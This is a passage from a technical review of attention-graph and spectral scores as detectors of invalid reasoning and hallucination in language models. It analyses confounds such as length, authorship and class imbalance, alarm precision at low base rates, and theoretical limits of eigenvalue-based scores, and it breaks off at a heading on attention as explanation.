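For the two larger models, the first layer also has a lower Mann–Whitney p-value than the later layer with the largest d. Since the group sizes are the same in both tests, the first layer must separate the two groups of proofs slightly better by rank. A model normally needs several stages of computation to work out whether a proof's seventh step follows from the earlier ones, because it first has to represent what those steps established. A signal in the first layer therefore more likely reflects wording or layout than validity.

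This evidence does not extend to Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini or Mistral-7B. Their top-ten lists contain no first-layer scores, so later processing may contribute more in those models. Even in the Llama models, a later layer could compute something about validity that coincidentally has a similar effect size, though the results can be explained without this.

Noël's breakdown by proof complexity raises a similar concern. He grouped the proofs by the number of Lean tactics they contain and calculated d for each group, using Llama-3.1-8B:

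| Tactics in the proof | Number of proofs | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 6.69 | Above 0.999 |
| 2–3 | 69 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
| 4–6 | 72 | 2.09 | 0.93 |
| 7 or more | 206 | 1.31 | 0.82 |

The effect is large in every group by the usual convention, as Noël emphasises, but it is strongest where there is the least reasoning to evaluate. A one-tactic proof has no chain of steps, and whether it works depends on what the tactic can do with that particular theorem. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters seems unlikely to predict this almost perfectly. A difference in format or vocabulary between the proofs labelled valid and those labelled invalid is a more plausible explanation.

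For proofs with seven or more tactics, which make up 45% of the set, a d of 1.31 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 74%. A detector of invalid steps would be most useful for these proofs. But whether a human or a model wrote the proof is still correlated with its validity in this group, so even this figure may overstate how well the score detects faulty logic.

To argue against a surface explanation, Noël cites layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, where HFER has a d of 2.39 and spectral entropy a d of only 0.08. He takes this to confirm that HFER captures the structure of the graph independently of output statistics. But spectral entropy is computed from the same graph and hidden states as HFER, so it isn't an output statistic. The result shows that the two scores can differ, but it doesn't show that HFER is independent of how predictable or familiar the text is.

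A more direct test would calculate similar scores without using the model's attention. *Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* (Balaji, 2026) builds graphs from the written reasoning alone, linking sentences whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their meaning) are similar. Its 2,400 reasoning traces cover mathematics, first-order logic and deduction. The same idea would apply to Lean proofs, but with a different unit from the sentence, such as the tactic. If a text-only score separated the MiniF2F proofs equally well, there would be little reason to attribute the result to attention.

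### Stable accuracy across lengths

Noël argues that the method does not exploit proof length, because its accuracy is similar for short and long proofs. He divided the proofs into five groups of about 91 each:

| Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 97.8% |
| 50–100 | 93.4% |
| 100–200 | 91.1% |
| 200–400 | 95.6% |
| More than 400 | 92.3% |

Stable accuracy would be good evidence if each group had a similar mix of valid and invalid proofs, but Noël doesn't report the mix. Suppose 95% of the shortest proofs are valid and 92% of the longest are invalid. A rule that used only length, accepting short proofs and rejecting long ones, would be 95% accurate on the shortest group and 92% accurate on the longest.

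His other results suggest that the long groups are very unbalanced. A d of 1.31 allows only about 74% accuracy when valid and invalid proofs are equally common. With such a weak signal, a detector can reach 92% only if about nine in ten proofs in the group are invalid, so that it can reject nearly everything. This estimate is rough because it assumes normally distributed scores and treats proofs with many tactics as equivalent to proofs with many tokens. But it is hard to see how accuracy in the long groups could otherwise reach 92 to 96%.

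So the length table does not rule out length as an explanation. Reporting AUROC within each length group would be more informative, since AUROC does not depend on how common invalid proofs are. Another option is to compare valid and invalid proofs of the same length, as some evaluations of informal reasoning do.

### The same scores on texts with no argument

Graph scores also change between texts that do not differ in validity. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Archaeology*, compared active and passive sentences, such as "The man wrote the book" and "The book was written by the man". These mean the same thing, and he matched the pairs for length. (He gives the number of pairs per language as 200 in the main text and 20 in the appendix.)

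In Phi-3-mini, the Fiedler value at layer 2 was 0.90 for active English sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models in the proof study, showed a similar drop of 0.74. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the Fiedler value works best, it differs by only 0.12 between valid and invalid proofs. Grammar alone can therefore change the Fiedler value by about six times the difference between valid and invalid proofs.

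But only some models show this effect. In five other models from the proof study, English passives changed the Fiedler value by an average of 0.04 or less in the early layers. In the Phi models, the drop is also confined to early layers, while the best proof scores for Phi-3.5-mini come from layers 22 to 28. Lean proofs also contain few English sentences. Passive sentences therefore don't explain the proof results, but they show that a low Fiedler value can occur without a logical problem.

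How a text is split into tokens can also affect the results. Noël gave Phi-4 the same 30 Japanese sentences in Japanese script and in the Latin alphabet. The Fiedler value was 0.78 for Japanese script and 0.25 for the Latin alphabet, which matched the value for English translations. In pilot tests, leaving out the final punctuation mark could raise the score for the Latin version. Human and model-written proofs may well differ in symbols, spacing and punctuation, and the proof study does not control for these differences.

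Bao and colleagues' number sequences are more relevant to the proof results because, in both Fiedler value and HFER, chaotic sequences differ from regular ones in the same direction as invalid proofs differ from valid ones. The trend also appears, somewhat more weakly, in two models in the proof study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A chaotic sequence is not a series of errors. Many of the sequences come from the logistic map, a formula that calculates each number from the one before:

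xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ(1 − xₜ)

With r = 3.2 the numbers settle into alternating between two values, and with r = 4.0 they are chaotic. In both cases, each number follows from the previous one by the same formula, apart from rounding. The scores seem to depend on whether the model can find a repeating pattern. If they measured whether each step follows from the last, they should be similar for the two sequences. For a sequence that repeats every 64 numbers, the attention graph at first resembles that of a chaotic sequence. It looks more regular after one full cycle, which takes 128 tokens because a comma follows every number.

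Bao and colleagues also shuffled the numbers, which kept the tokens but destroyed their order. The differences between types of sequence became much smaller, so the scores respond to regular order and not just to the variety of tokens. Valid proofs could score as regular because they are familiar. MiniF2F has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its human proofs.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from attention. Bao and colleagues calculated a version of HFER from the hidden states alone, replacing the graph's frequencies with fixed ones that depend only on token order. This is equivalent to using the same graph, a chain of tokens, for every text of a given length. The broad differences between regular and chaotic sequences remained, although the attention graph separated several types more clearly. The same calculation on MiniF2F would show how much of HFER's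 success with proofs depends on attention.

### Mistral-7B and the sliding window

Noël attributes Mistral-7B's stronger results with smoothness to its sliding window. He suggests that the window shifts information about validity from the graph's overall frequencies to local coherence. But a typical proof fits entirely inside the window, so the window can't change the scores directly.

The window could still have an indirect effect. If Mistral-7B was trained on longer texts, the window may have shaped the attention patterns it learned, and those patterns could persist in short texts. Testing this would require two models that differ only in whether they had a window during training. Comparing Mistral-7B with other companies' models can't isolate the window's effect, because their training data and many other details also differ.

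The shift between scores is also smaller than Noël's discussion suggests. He compares smoothness at layer 26 (d = 2.09) with HFER at layer 11 (d = 1.57), but his full results list a larger HFER effect at layer 30 (d = 1.87). Phi-3.5-mini, which he lists as having full attention, shows a similar gap, with d = 3.30 for smoothness and 3.16 for HFER.

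## How accurate the scores are on informal step-by-step reasoning

Attention scores do much worse on reasoning in ordinary prose than on formal proofs. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, a single score classifies roughly two out of three solutions correctly. The labels in these tests mostly record whether the final answer was right, so the results only indirectly measure how well a score detects invalid steps.

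### Competition problems solved in prose

Noël tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 step-by-step solutions to competition problems from MATH. The best score, the Fiedler value at layer 14, had a d of 0.78, compared with 3.02 for the same model's best score on formal proofs. MATH includes a reference answer for each problem but no labels for the steps of a model's solution, so "valid" here most likely means that the final answer was right.

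| Method | Accuracy on all 227 solutions | Accuracy on a balanced sample of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 76.6% | 50.0% |
| Random forest, a trained classifier | 74.5% | – |
| Threshold on a graph score | 77.1% | 68.4% |

On the full set, the threshold classified 175 solutions correctly (77.1%), one more than always guessing the more common label (76.6%). This small gain doesn't make the score worthless, because when one label covers 76.6% of the texts, a score with a d of 0.78 can barely improve on the baseline. If the scores follow normal distributions, even the best possible threshold reaches only about 77.5%.

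The balanced sample is more informative. Its accuracy of 68.4% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it is consistent with the 65% that an effect size of d = 0.78 would predict. With 227 solutions, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.78.

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so computing five scores at each layer gives 80 candidates. If all 80 were uninformative and independent, the best would still reach a d of about 0.4 by chance on a set this size. The observed 0.78 is well above that, so some of the signal is probably real. It is likely to be weaker on new solutions, however, if the same data was used to choose the score.

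Noël also writes that the threshold outperforms supervised classifiers, an effect he calls "inverse overfitting". The only trained classifier in his comparison is the random forest, and he gives no figure for it on balanced data. On the full set it did worse than always guessing the same label, so it had probably overfitted a small sample. The threshold's lead of six solutions over the random forest is therefore little evidence of how well a well-trained probe could do.

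He attributes the shift from HFER to the Fiedler value to the different kinds of error. A bad step in Lean, he says, breaks the syntax locally, which HFER detects, while a bad argument in prose stays grammatical and fractures the whole attention graph. But for Llama-3.2-1B, the Fiedler value already had the largest effect on proofs, at layer 0, so the main change for this model is the move to layer 14. That is the second-to-last layer, so the signal there could at least depend on how the model processed the argument.

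The effect size may have dropped partly because authorship largely matched validity in the proof data. If a single model wrote all the MATH solutions, authorship can't help separate valid solutions from invalid ones. The d of 0.78 is also fairly close to the 1.10 that Noël found when he corrupted human proofs. He writes in the abstract that the method generalises to informal reasoning, but in the limitations section he restricts the validation to formal proofs and says the claims do not extend to unstructured text.

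### Grade-school and unanswerable word problems

Binkowski and colleagues provide a larger test. They ran four models on GSM8K and on UMWP, a set of 5,200 word problems. The raw score in their comparison is the LLM-Check attention score, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. They also trained six probes on attention features, and the table gives the best of the six in each case:

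| Model | GSM8K, raw score | GSM8K, best probe | UMWP, raw score | UMWP, best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.743 | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.809 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.741 | 0.854 | 0.757 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.722 | 0.879 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.712 | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.876 |

These are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the raw score would classify 65 to 70% of a balanced sample correctly, about the same as the Fiedler value on MATH, and the best probes would classify 73 to 81% correctly. SinkProbe, which uses the strongest attention sinks in every head, was the best probe in five of the eight cases.

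The GSM8K figures are fairly imprecise because wrong answers were rare. Phi-3.5-mini gave only 138 of them, and the AUROC of its raw score had a standard deviation of 0.069 across the five test folds.

According to the paper's main text, a language model judged the answers for every dataset, but in the appendix, a program checked the GSM8K answers. Both methods label only the final answer, not the individual steps. The team also dropped responses that ran past 2,048 tokens or never stated an answer. For Phi-3.5-mini on GSM8K, this removed 162 responses, more than the number of wrong answers that remained. Some of the removed responses probably contained faulty reasoning, and it is unclear whether the scores would have detected it.

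UMWP may test something different from GSM8K. Binkowski and colleagues describe its problems as university-level, but the title of the paper they cite for it refers to unanswerable word problems. If a model gives a number for an unanswerable problem, its answer can't follow from the premises, so the reasoning is invalid in the strict sense. But if unanswerable questions simply produce unusual attention, a score could detect these cases without measuring whether the reasoning is valid.

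Labeling solutions by their final answers explains little of the gap between these AUROCs and 1. Some solutions with correct answers contain faulty steps, so a detector that flagged exactly the solutions with faulty steps would score below 1. At the rates in ProcessBench, it would still reach an AUROC of about 0.98 on GSM8K and 0.91 on MATH, assuming every solution with a wrong answer contains a faulty step.

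The bigger worry is that a score can predict wrong answers without detecting faulty steps, for example by tracking how difficult the problem is.

### Other training-free signals and transfer between models

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, tested several detectors on GSM8K that need neither training nor attention weights. One was perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds the answer's tokens. Another was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. Two of their models also appear in the comparison by Binkowski and colleagues:

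| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Raw attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.654 | 0.711 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.652 | 0.726 | 0.752 |

The attention score does slightly better than semantic entropy and needs only one pass through the model, whereas semantic entropy needs several sampled answers. But the attention figures come from a different study, which used different answers and whose results varied by about 0.05 between folds, so this small lead is weak evidence that the attention score is more accurate. Its lead over perplexity is larger, although on formal proofs log-probability, which carries the same information as perplexity, did slightly better than HFER.

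Deng and colleagues also tested how well trained detectors transfer by training a probe on LapEigvals features from two families of models and applying it to a third. On GSM8K, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the six Llama and Qwen models, which is close to guessing. When Binkowski and colleagues trained and tested a LapEigvals probe on the same model, it reached 0.78 to 0.83. The advantage of a trained probe therefore seems to depend on having labels from the model it monitors. A raw score has no learned weights to transfer, but its threshold, and perhaps its direction, still has to fit the new model.

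None of these figures is a proven upper limit on accuracy. The probes beat the raw score in all eight combinations of model and dataset, so attention matrices contain information about wrong answers that averaging over heads loses. A better way of combining heads, found without labels, might recover some of it. The models in the attention experiments are also small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. Proving a limit would require showing that no calculation on the attention weights could do better, which testing a handful of scores can't do.

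### Length as a confound

The figures could also be too high because of differences in solution length. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and models get them wrong more often, so a score that changes with length would separate right from wrong answers even if it didn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

Dahlem and colleagues report that the LLM-Check attention score tends to fall as a text gets longer, and that scores based on the spread of hidden states also depend on the number of tokens. Length has much less effect on averages of output probabilities, such as perplexity.

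Solution length might explain why the attention score did better than perplexity on GSM8K. If wrong solutions are longer, longer solutions get lower attention scores, and low scores are treated as a sign of error, length alone would push the AUROC above 0.5.

In GPT-2, Dahlem and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between text length and the Fiedler value. Dividing the value by the square root of the length didn't remove the dependence on length but reversed it, giving a correlation of −0.61.

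They also cite two earlier studies of the problem. Santilli and colleagues (2025) showed that a length bias shared by detector scores and correctness labels distorts the ranking of detectors by AUROC. Janiak and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules based on length can match complex detectors under standard automatic evaluation. In the hallucination data that Dahlem and colleagues used, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on the HaluEval benchmark. It reached 0.74 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

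To control for length, they compare only texts of similar length. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the texts by response length and divide them into equally large groups.
2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, and keep only the part of the score that the line does not explain.
3. Calculate the AUROC within each group.
4. Average the results, weighting each group by its number of pairs of one hallucinated and one sound text.

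In symbols, with w_b as the share of all such pairs that fall in group b:

length-controlled AUROC = Σ_b w_b × AUROC_b

Suppose 10 of 100 short answers and 90 of 100 long ones are hallucinated. A score that depends only on length group, and is higher for long answers, would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one 81% of the time and tie them 18% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within each length group all the answers tie, so the length-controlled AUROC is 0.50.

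Controlling for length lowered AUROCs in one study by as much as 0.28. The main attention measures still scored 0.62 to 0.84 after this control, so length doesn't fully explain their accuracy. On newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, AUROCs on HaluEval ranged from 0.66 to 0.79. On TruthfulQA, all methods were close to chance.

These figures may not hold for reasoning. They come mainly from conductance, which describes how much attention crosses the weakest division of the graph, and a related singular value, rather than from the scores tested on MATH and GSM8K. The texts were short benchmark answers, with median lengths of 7 to 31 tokens. On HaluEval, almost none of the shortest quarter of answers were hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter, so sound and hallucinated answers rarely had similar lengths.

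Dahlem and colleagues also used the labels to choose each score's direction, reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. With 150 texts of each kind, a random score would average an AUROC of about 0.53 under this rule.

The MATH, GSM8K and UMWP figures above are not adjusted for length. Controlling for length lowered conductance's AUROC by 0.13 on HaluEval with the small model Pythia-160M. A drop of that size on GSM8K would leave the raw attention score's AUROC at 0.58 to 0.62. The actual drop may be smaller, because length and correctness are probably less closely linked on GSM8K than on HaluEval. The scores, labels and lengths from the experiment are enough to calculate it.

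### Changes of direction between tasks

Whether high or low values suggest a hallucination also depends on the task. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated answers had much lower conductance than sound ones on HaluEval (d = −2.6) but slightly higher conductance on MedHallu (d = +0.3). Dahlem and colleagues also divided the texts into thirds by conductance. On HaluEval, 47.5% of hallucinations fell in the lowest third, and on MedHallu 45.1% fell in the highest.

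They suggest that attention is stuck on a few tokens in HaluEval's hallucinations and spread too thinly in MedHallu's.

Differences in answer length could also explain the reversal. Hallucinated answers tend to be longer in HaluEval (a correlation of +0.70) and slightly shorter in MedHallu (−0.21), so any score that depends on length would tend to change direction between the two. Dahlem and colleagues report that the reversal remains after controlling for length. But they also found that conductance kept the same direction across length groups in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the direction can change even within one benchmark.

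Spectral entropy also changes direction between studies. High values are associated with valid proofs in Noël's proof study, but with hallucinated calls to outside software in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*. Both papers use the same formula and include Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so neither the definition nor the choice of models seems to explain the difference.

The type of text might explain why the scores run in opposite directions for proofs and software calls. A correct call follows a rigid format, and Bao and colleagues found that more regular number sequences had lower spectral entropy. Proofs vary more in form, so a valid proof need not be especially regular. This explanation is untested, but whatever the cause, a user who applied the proof study's direction to software calls would rank the suspect calls as the safest.

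Ordinary prose reasoning is a third type of text, and there is little evidence about which direction applies to it.

### Graphs built from the text alone

*Sparse Spectral Signatures of Reasoning* tests whether graph scores can work without access to the model's internals. It builds its graphs from sentences instead of attention.

The study covers three kinds of reasoning and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights are not public. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the scores separated correct from incorrect reasoning at p < 0.05. The highest AUROC was 0.77. Adding the graph scores to simpler text measures raised AUROC by up to 14.9%.

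Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result among the 12 combinations, so text-only graphs clearly carry some signal. But even a fairly weak score can be significant here. Each combination has 200 of the 2,400 traces, and if those were split evenly between correct and incorrect, an AUROC of about 0.58 would be enough.

The best result, 0.77, is close to the 0.70 to 0.77 that the raw attention score reached on word problems. This weakens the case that attention is necessary but doesn't settle it, because the tasks and models differ and 0.77 is the highest of 12 results. A direct test would calculate both kinds of score on the same traces and check whether adding attention to the text-only scores improves detection. It would need strong text baselines, because the largest gains came where the simpler text measures were weakest.

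Text-only scores also have a practical advantage, since they work with models that a company offers only through an interface.

### Finding the faulty step, and longer reasoning

A reviewer would usually want to know which step is wrong. Each study in this section gives one score to a whole text, so the results don't show whether attention can be used to find the wrong step. ProcessBench could be used to test this, because experts marked the earliest error in each of its solutions.

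Averaging over a whole text makes a single bad step hard to detect. If the step takes up 20 tokens of a 400-token solution, averaging shrinks any difference in those tokens to a twentieth of its size. In a 10,000-token solution, it shrinks to one five-hundredth. So a whole-text score that predicts wrong answers on long solutions is unlikely to be responding to one bad step, unless the error also affects attention in later text.

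Software can compute a score at the end of every step and look for a sudden change, because the causal mask makes each row of attention the same whether or not the text continues. But scores drift with length even without an error, so the software would have to compare each step with steps at similar positions in sound solutions. Chuang and colleagues' probe was much less accurate on fixed chunks of text than on annotated spans, which gives some idea of the difficulty.

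Models that reason at length often drop a flawed approach and start again, so a trace with a correct final answer can contain several abandoned, invalid steps. A label based on the final answer would count the whole trace as valid, and a detector that correctly flagged the abandoned steps would be scored as wrong.

The accuracy figures in the attention results above may not hold for traces of tens of thousands of tokens, because they come from much shorter texts. Binkowski and colleagues excluded anything over 2,048 tokens, and the answers in the length-control study were rarely more than a few sentences.

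### How many alarms would be correct

In practice, invalid reasoning may be much rarer than in these test sets. Suppose 5% of traces are invalid, and a detector catches 82% of them (its sensitivity) while correctly passing 82% of the valid ones (its specificity). On balanced data, that is slightly better than the best trained probe on word problems would be expected to do. Out of 1,000 traces:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
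|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Valid | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 41 of the 212 alarms, about 19%, are correct. Sensitivity and specificity would both have to reach 95% for half the alarms to be correct.

Such a detector could still help reviewers choose which traces to check. A reviewer who checked only the 212 flagged traces would find 41 of the 50 invalid ones, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size. The detector would be a poor basis for rejecting traces automatically, since about four out of five rejected traces would be valid.

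The results on software calls show how a high detection rate can hide this problem. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* describes single scores as near-perfect detectors because they caught up to 98.2% of hallucinated calls. The published precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct, makes it possible to work out how many valid calls they flagged as well:

| Model and score | Hallucinated calls flagged | Valid calls flagged | Precision | Precision if every call were flagged |
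|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, smoothness at layer 26 | 98.2% | 88% | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| Mistral-7B, spectral entropy at layer 3 | 94.7% | 88% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, smoothness at layer 7 | 78.0% | 29% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

The Llama detector had an AUROC of 0.541 and flagged about 90% of all calls, so its alarms were barely more reliable than flagging every call. The Qwen detector missed more hallucinations but was much better at telling hallucinated calls from the rest.

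Precision can also be high because the model makes many errors. On financial tasks, where 61.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's calls were hallucinated, a rule combining three scores reached 81.0% precision and caught 86.1% of the hallucinated calls, but it also flagged about 32% of the valid ones. If only 5% of calls were hallucinated, the same rule's precision would be about 12%.

A stricter rule makes alarms more reliable but misses more errors. On the general tasks, one combination of five scores flagged none of Llama's 783 valid calls but only 22 of its 217 hallucinated ones, missing about nine in ten. That combination is one of about 265 million possible sets of five from the model's 128 scores, so it could still give false alarms on new calls.

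## What attention patterns leave out of a logical step

Better scores or larger models might lower the error rates on informal reasoning, but no threshold can remove certain errors. A valid step and an invalid one may produce the same attention weights, or different weights that give the same score. In either case, any threshold will accept both steps or reject both.

### Orientation blindness

Dahlem and colleagues proved a limit of this kind. They first rescale the attention matrix by dividing each weight by the square root of the total attention that the receiving token gets. Like any square matrix, the rescaled matrix M is the sum of two parts:

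M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2

The symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, gives the strength of the link between each pair of tokens. The antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, gives the direction in which each link is stronger and by how much. Transposing M reverses every link, which leaves the symmetric part unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part.

The theorem covers scores computed from the eigenvalues of M's symmetric part or from M's singular values, which describe how strongly M stretches vectors in different directions. Every such score is the same for M and its transpose Mᵀ, which Dahlem and colleagues call orientation blindness.

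In their two-token example, the matrix M has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the second token attends to the first. Its transpose, Mᵀ, has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the first token attends to the second. Both matrices have the same symmetric part, with rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and the same singular values, 1 and 0.

M and Mᵀ have the same symmetric part, so the eigenvalues of that part are the same for both. For the singular values, the proof uses a larger matrix H, with blocks (0, M) in its top half and (Mᵀ, 0) in its bottom half. The eigenvalues of H are the singular values of M and their negatives. Swapping the two halves of H, rows and columns together, exchanges M and Mᵀ without changing the eigenvalues, so M and Mᵀ have the same singular values.

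A score of this kind can still depend on how lopsided the links are. Dahlem and colleagues measure this lopsidedness with an asymmetry coefficient, G, which is the size of M's antisymmetric part divided by the size of M. The size of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example, G is about 0.71 for both M and Mᵀ.

### The causal mask already fixes the direction

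The theorem matters less for models that generate text than for models such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions. In a text-generating model, the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. This rules out the transposed matrix Mᵀ, so a score never needs to distinguish it from M.

Noël's symmetrising step, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2, doesn't lose any information about a causal head either. A is zero above the diagonal, so each weight below the diagonal is twice the matching entry of W. Even the graph Laplacian, which omits self-attention, is enough to recover A, because each token's attention weights sum to 1.

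The method loses the differences between heads when it averages over them. Suppose one head gives two premises weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 for each premise, the same as if both heads had given each premise 0.4.

The method loses much more information when it keeps only eigenvalues. A causal attention matrix for 100 tokens contains 4,950 weights that can vary freely, but its Laplacian has only 99 eigenvalues besides the one that is always zero. The Fiedler value is one of those 99.

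The direction of attention also has little to do with logic. "n is even, so n² is even" and "n² is even, because n is even" make the same inference, but in the first, the tokens of the conclusion can attend to the premise, while in the second, only the tokens of the premise can attend to the conclusion. The direction follows the order of the text, so a score that recovered it would not show which statement supports which.

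In a causal model, G has a simpler meaning than lopsidedness. If S is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of M and T is the sum of the squared diagonal entries, then

G² = S / (2(S + T))

G therefore rises as tokens attend less to themselves, and it can't exceed 0.71. It is related to the LLM-Check attention score, which also depends on how much tokens attend to themselves.

G was a weak signal of hallucination. After controlling for length, Dahlem and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.63 for most combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions, both on HaluEval, were 0.78 for the decoder of Flan-T5 and 0.82 for Pythia-160M. Adding G to a trained probe that already used symmetric measures raised its AUROC by 0.012 on average. Dahlem and colleagues attribute the larger gain of 0.025 for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval to orientation information, but G has the same value for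 M and Mᵀ, so it can't carry information about orientation. The gain more likely comes from the strength of self-attention.

Dahlem and colleagues also count the lookback ratio among the orientation-blind scores, which seems to be a mistake. In the example matrix A, the third token's ratio is 0.33, but transposing A changes that token's row to (0, 0, 0.5) and its ratio to 0. They also describe LapEigvals as using a symmetrised graph, whereas the version Binkowski and colleagues analyse keeps the triangular matrix.

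### Two premises with the same eigenvalues

Attention patterns leave out something more important for logic when a step draws on the wrong premise. For example, in "All squares are rectangles. All squares are rhombuses. So all squares have four right angles," the conclusion follows from the first sentence but not the second, given what the words mean.

Let token 1 be the opening marker, let tokens 2 and 3 stand for the rectangle and rhombus premises, and let token 4 stand for the conclusion. Each premise gives half of its attention to the marker and half to itself. The attention weights are:

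- **Token 1:** (1, 0, 0, 0)
- **Token 2:** (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)
- **Token 3:** (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)
- **Token 4, drawing mainly on the rectangle premise:** (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1)
- **Token 4, drawing mainly on the rhombus premise:** (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1)

Swapping the labels of tokens 2 and 3 turns one version of the matrix into the other. The same swap turns one Laplacian into the other. If a list of four numbers is an eigenvector of the rectangle Laplacian, exchanging its second and third numbers gives an eigenvector of the rhombus Laplacian with the same eigenvalue. All the eigenvalues therefore match, and so does any score that ignores which token is which:

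| Score | Mainly the rectangle premise | Mainly the rhombus premise |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0, 0.34, 0.61, 0.95 | 0, 0.34, 0.61, 0.95 |
| LLM-Check attention score | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Entropy of last row | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Lookback ratio of last row | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Topological divergence | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sink scores of tokens 2 and 3 | 0.37, 0.35 | 0.23, 0.55 |

(For the lookback ratio and topological divergence, the first three tokens count as the prompt.) The asymmetry coefficient and the singular values of M also match, for the same reason.

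Sink scores and the LapEigvals eigenvalues do change, because both average the attention a token receives over the tokens that could have attended to it. Token 2 has three such tokens and token 3 has two, so the same amount of attention gives token 3 a higher average. This difference reflects the position of a premise rather than its relevance. If the text listed the rhombus premise first, the sound version of the step would get the sink scores that the unsound version gets now.

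Scores that use hidden states can also change when the conclusion draws on a different premise. Suppose the four tokens have hidden states of 0, 1, 3 and 1, so the conclusion resembles the rectangle premise. The Dirichlet energy is 2.95 when the conclusion draws mainly on that premise and 3.75 when it draws mainly on the rhombus premise. HFER, smoothness and spectral entropy can also differ between the two cases.

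But the energy depends on how similar the hidden states are, not on whether the premise supports the conclusion. If the conclusion's hidden state were 3, like that of the rhombus premise, the energies would be 4.15 for the rectangle premise and 3.35 for the rhombus premise, and the unsound step would look smoother. A step that repeats a premise would also tend to look smoother than one that derives something new from it. The hidden states of a real model might encode logical support in some form, but the formula does not isolate it.

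Dirichlet energy also shows that orientation matters little here. It is computed only from the hidden states and the symmetrised attention matrix, so it doesn't depend on orientation, but it still changes with the premise.

The example concerns a single attention matrix. In a real model, drawing on a different premise would change the conclusion's hidden state, which would change the queries and keys in later layers. The eigenvalues in those layers could then differ between the sound and the unsound step, but whether they do, and in which direction, depends on what the model has learned.

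A detector could avoid the problem by looking up the attention weight on each premise directly. It would then have to identify which premise the conclusion requires, which is most of the work of checking the step.

### Value vectors and feed-forward layers

Even the complete set of attention weights leaves out much of what determines whether a step is right. In a toy calculation, the same weights can produce both "7 + 5 = 12" and "7 + 5 = 13". Suppose a head gives each number a weight of 0.5, and the value vectors hold the numbers themselves. The head's output is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6. If the feed-forward part then doubles its input, the result is 12, but if it doubles its input and adds 1, the result is 13.

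Suppose the value vector for the 5 wrongly holds a 6. The head's output is then 6.5, and doubling it gives 13. Or suppose the value vectors are right, but the feed-forward part doubles its input and adds 1, which also gives 13. All three calculations use the same attention weights. Real models do arithmetic in more complicated ways, but they have the same parts.

Two inputs to the same model can produce the same attention weights at a head but different value vectors. In the original transformer, a hidden state has 512 entries and each head's keys have 64. At least 448 independent directions in the hidden state therefore have no effect on that head's keys, but they can affect its value vectors. Knowing the lengths of the value vectors as well as the attention weights still wouldn't tell us what the vectors contain, because vectors of the same length can have different entries.

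A model predicts the token after "7 + 5 =" from its hidden state at the equals sign. Because of the causal mask, the attention weights up to that point depend only on the text up to that point, so they are identical whether the next token turns out to be "12" or "13". If the next token is sampled from the model's probabilities, it may be "13" even when the model gives "12" a higher probability. Those attention weights therefore can't distinguish this error from the right answer.

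When two texts are identical up to the answer, "12" or "13", their attention patterns can differ only from the answer token onwards. Later tokens may attend to a surprising answer differently from an expected one, and a score computed over the whole text could pick up that difference. The score would then measure how the model responds to a mistake after making it, and a model that is confidently wrong about a sum may not respond at all.

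Dahlem and colleagues say their measures can't detect some failures, including errors in value vectors. They also cite Geva and colleagues (2021) and Meng and colleagues (2022), who found that feed-forward layers store factual associations. A hallucination could therefore come from a failed retrieval in those layers while attention looks normal. This evidence concerns facts, not arithmetic or deduction.

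They interpret their near-chance results on TruthfulQA this way because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it with normal attention. But they acknowledge that graph scores might miss any kind of error in texts as short as these answers, which have a median length of only 10 tokens.

### The debate over attention as explanation

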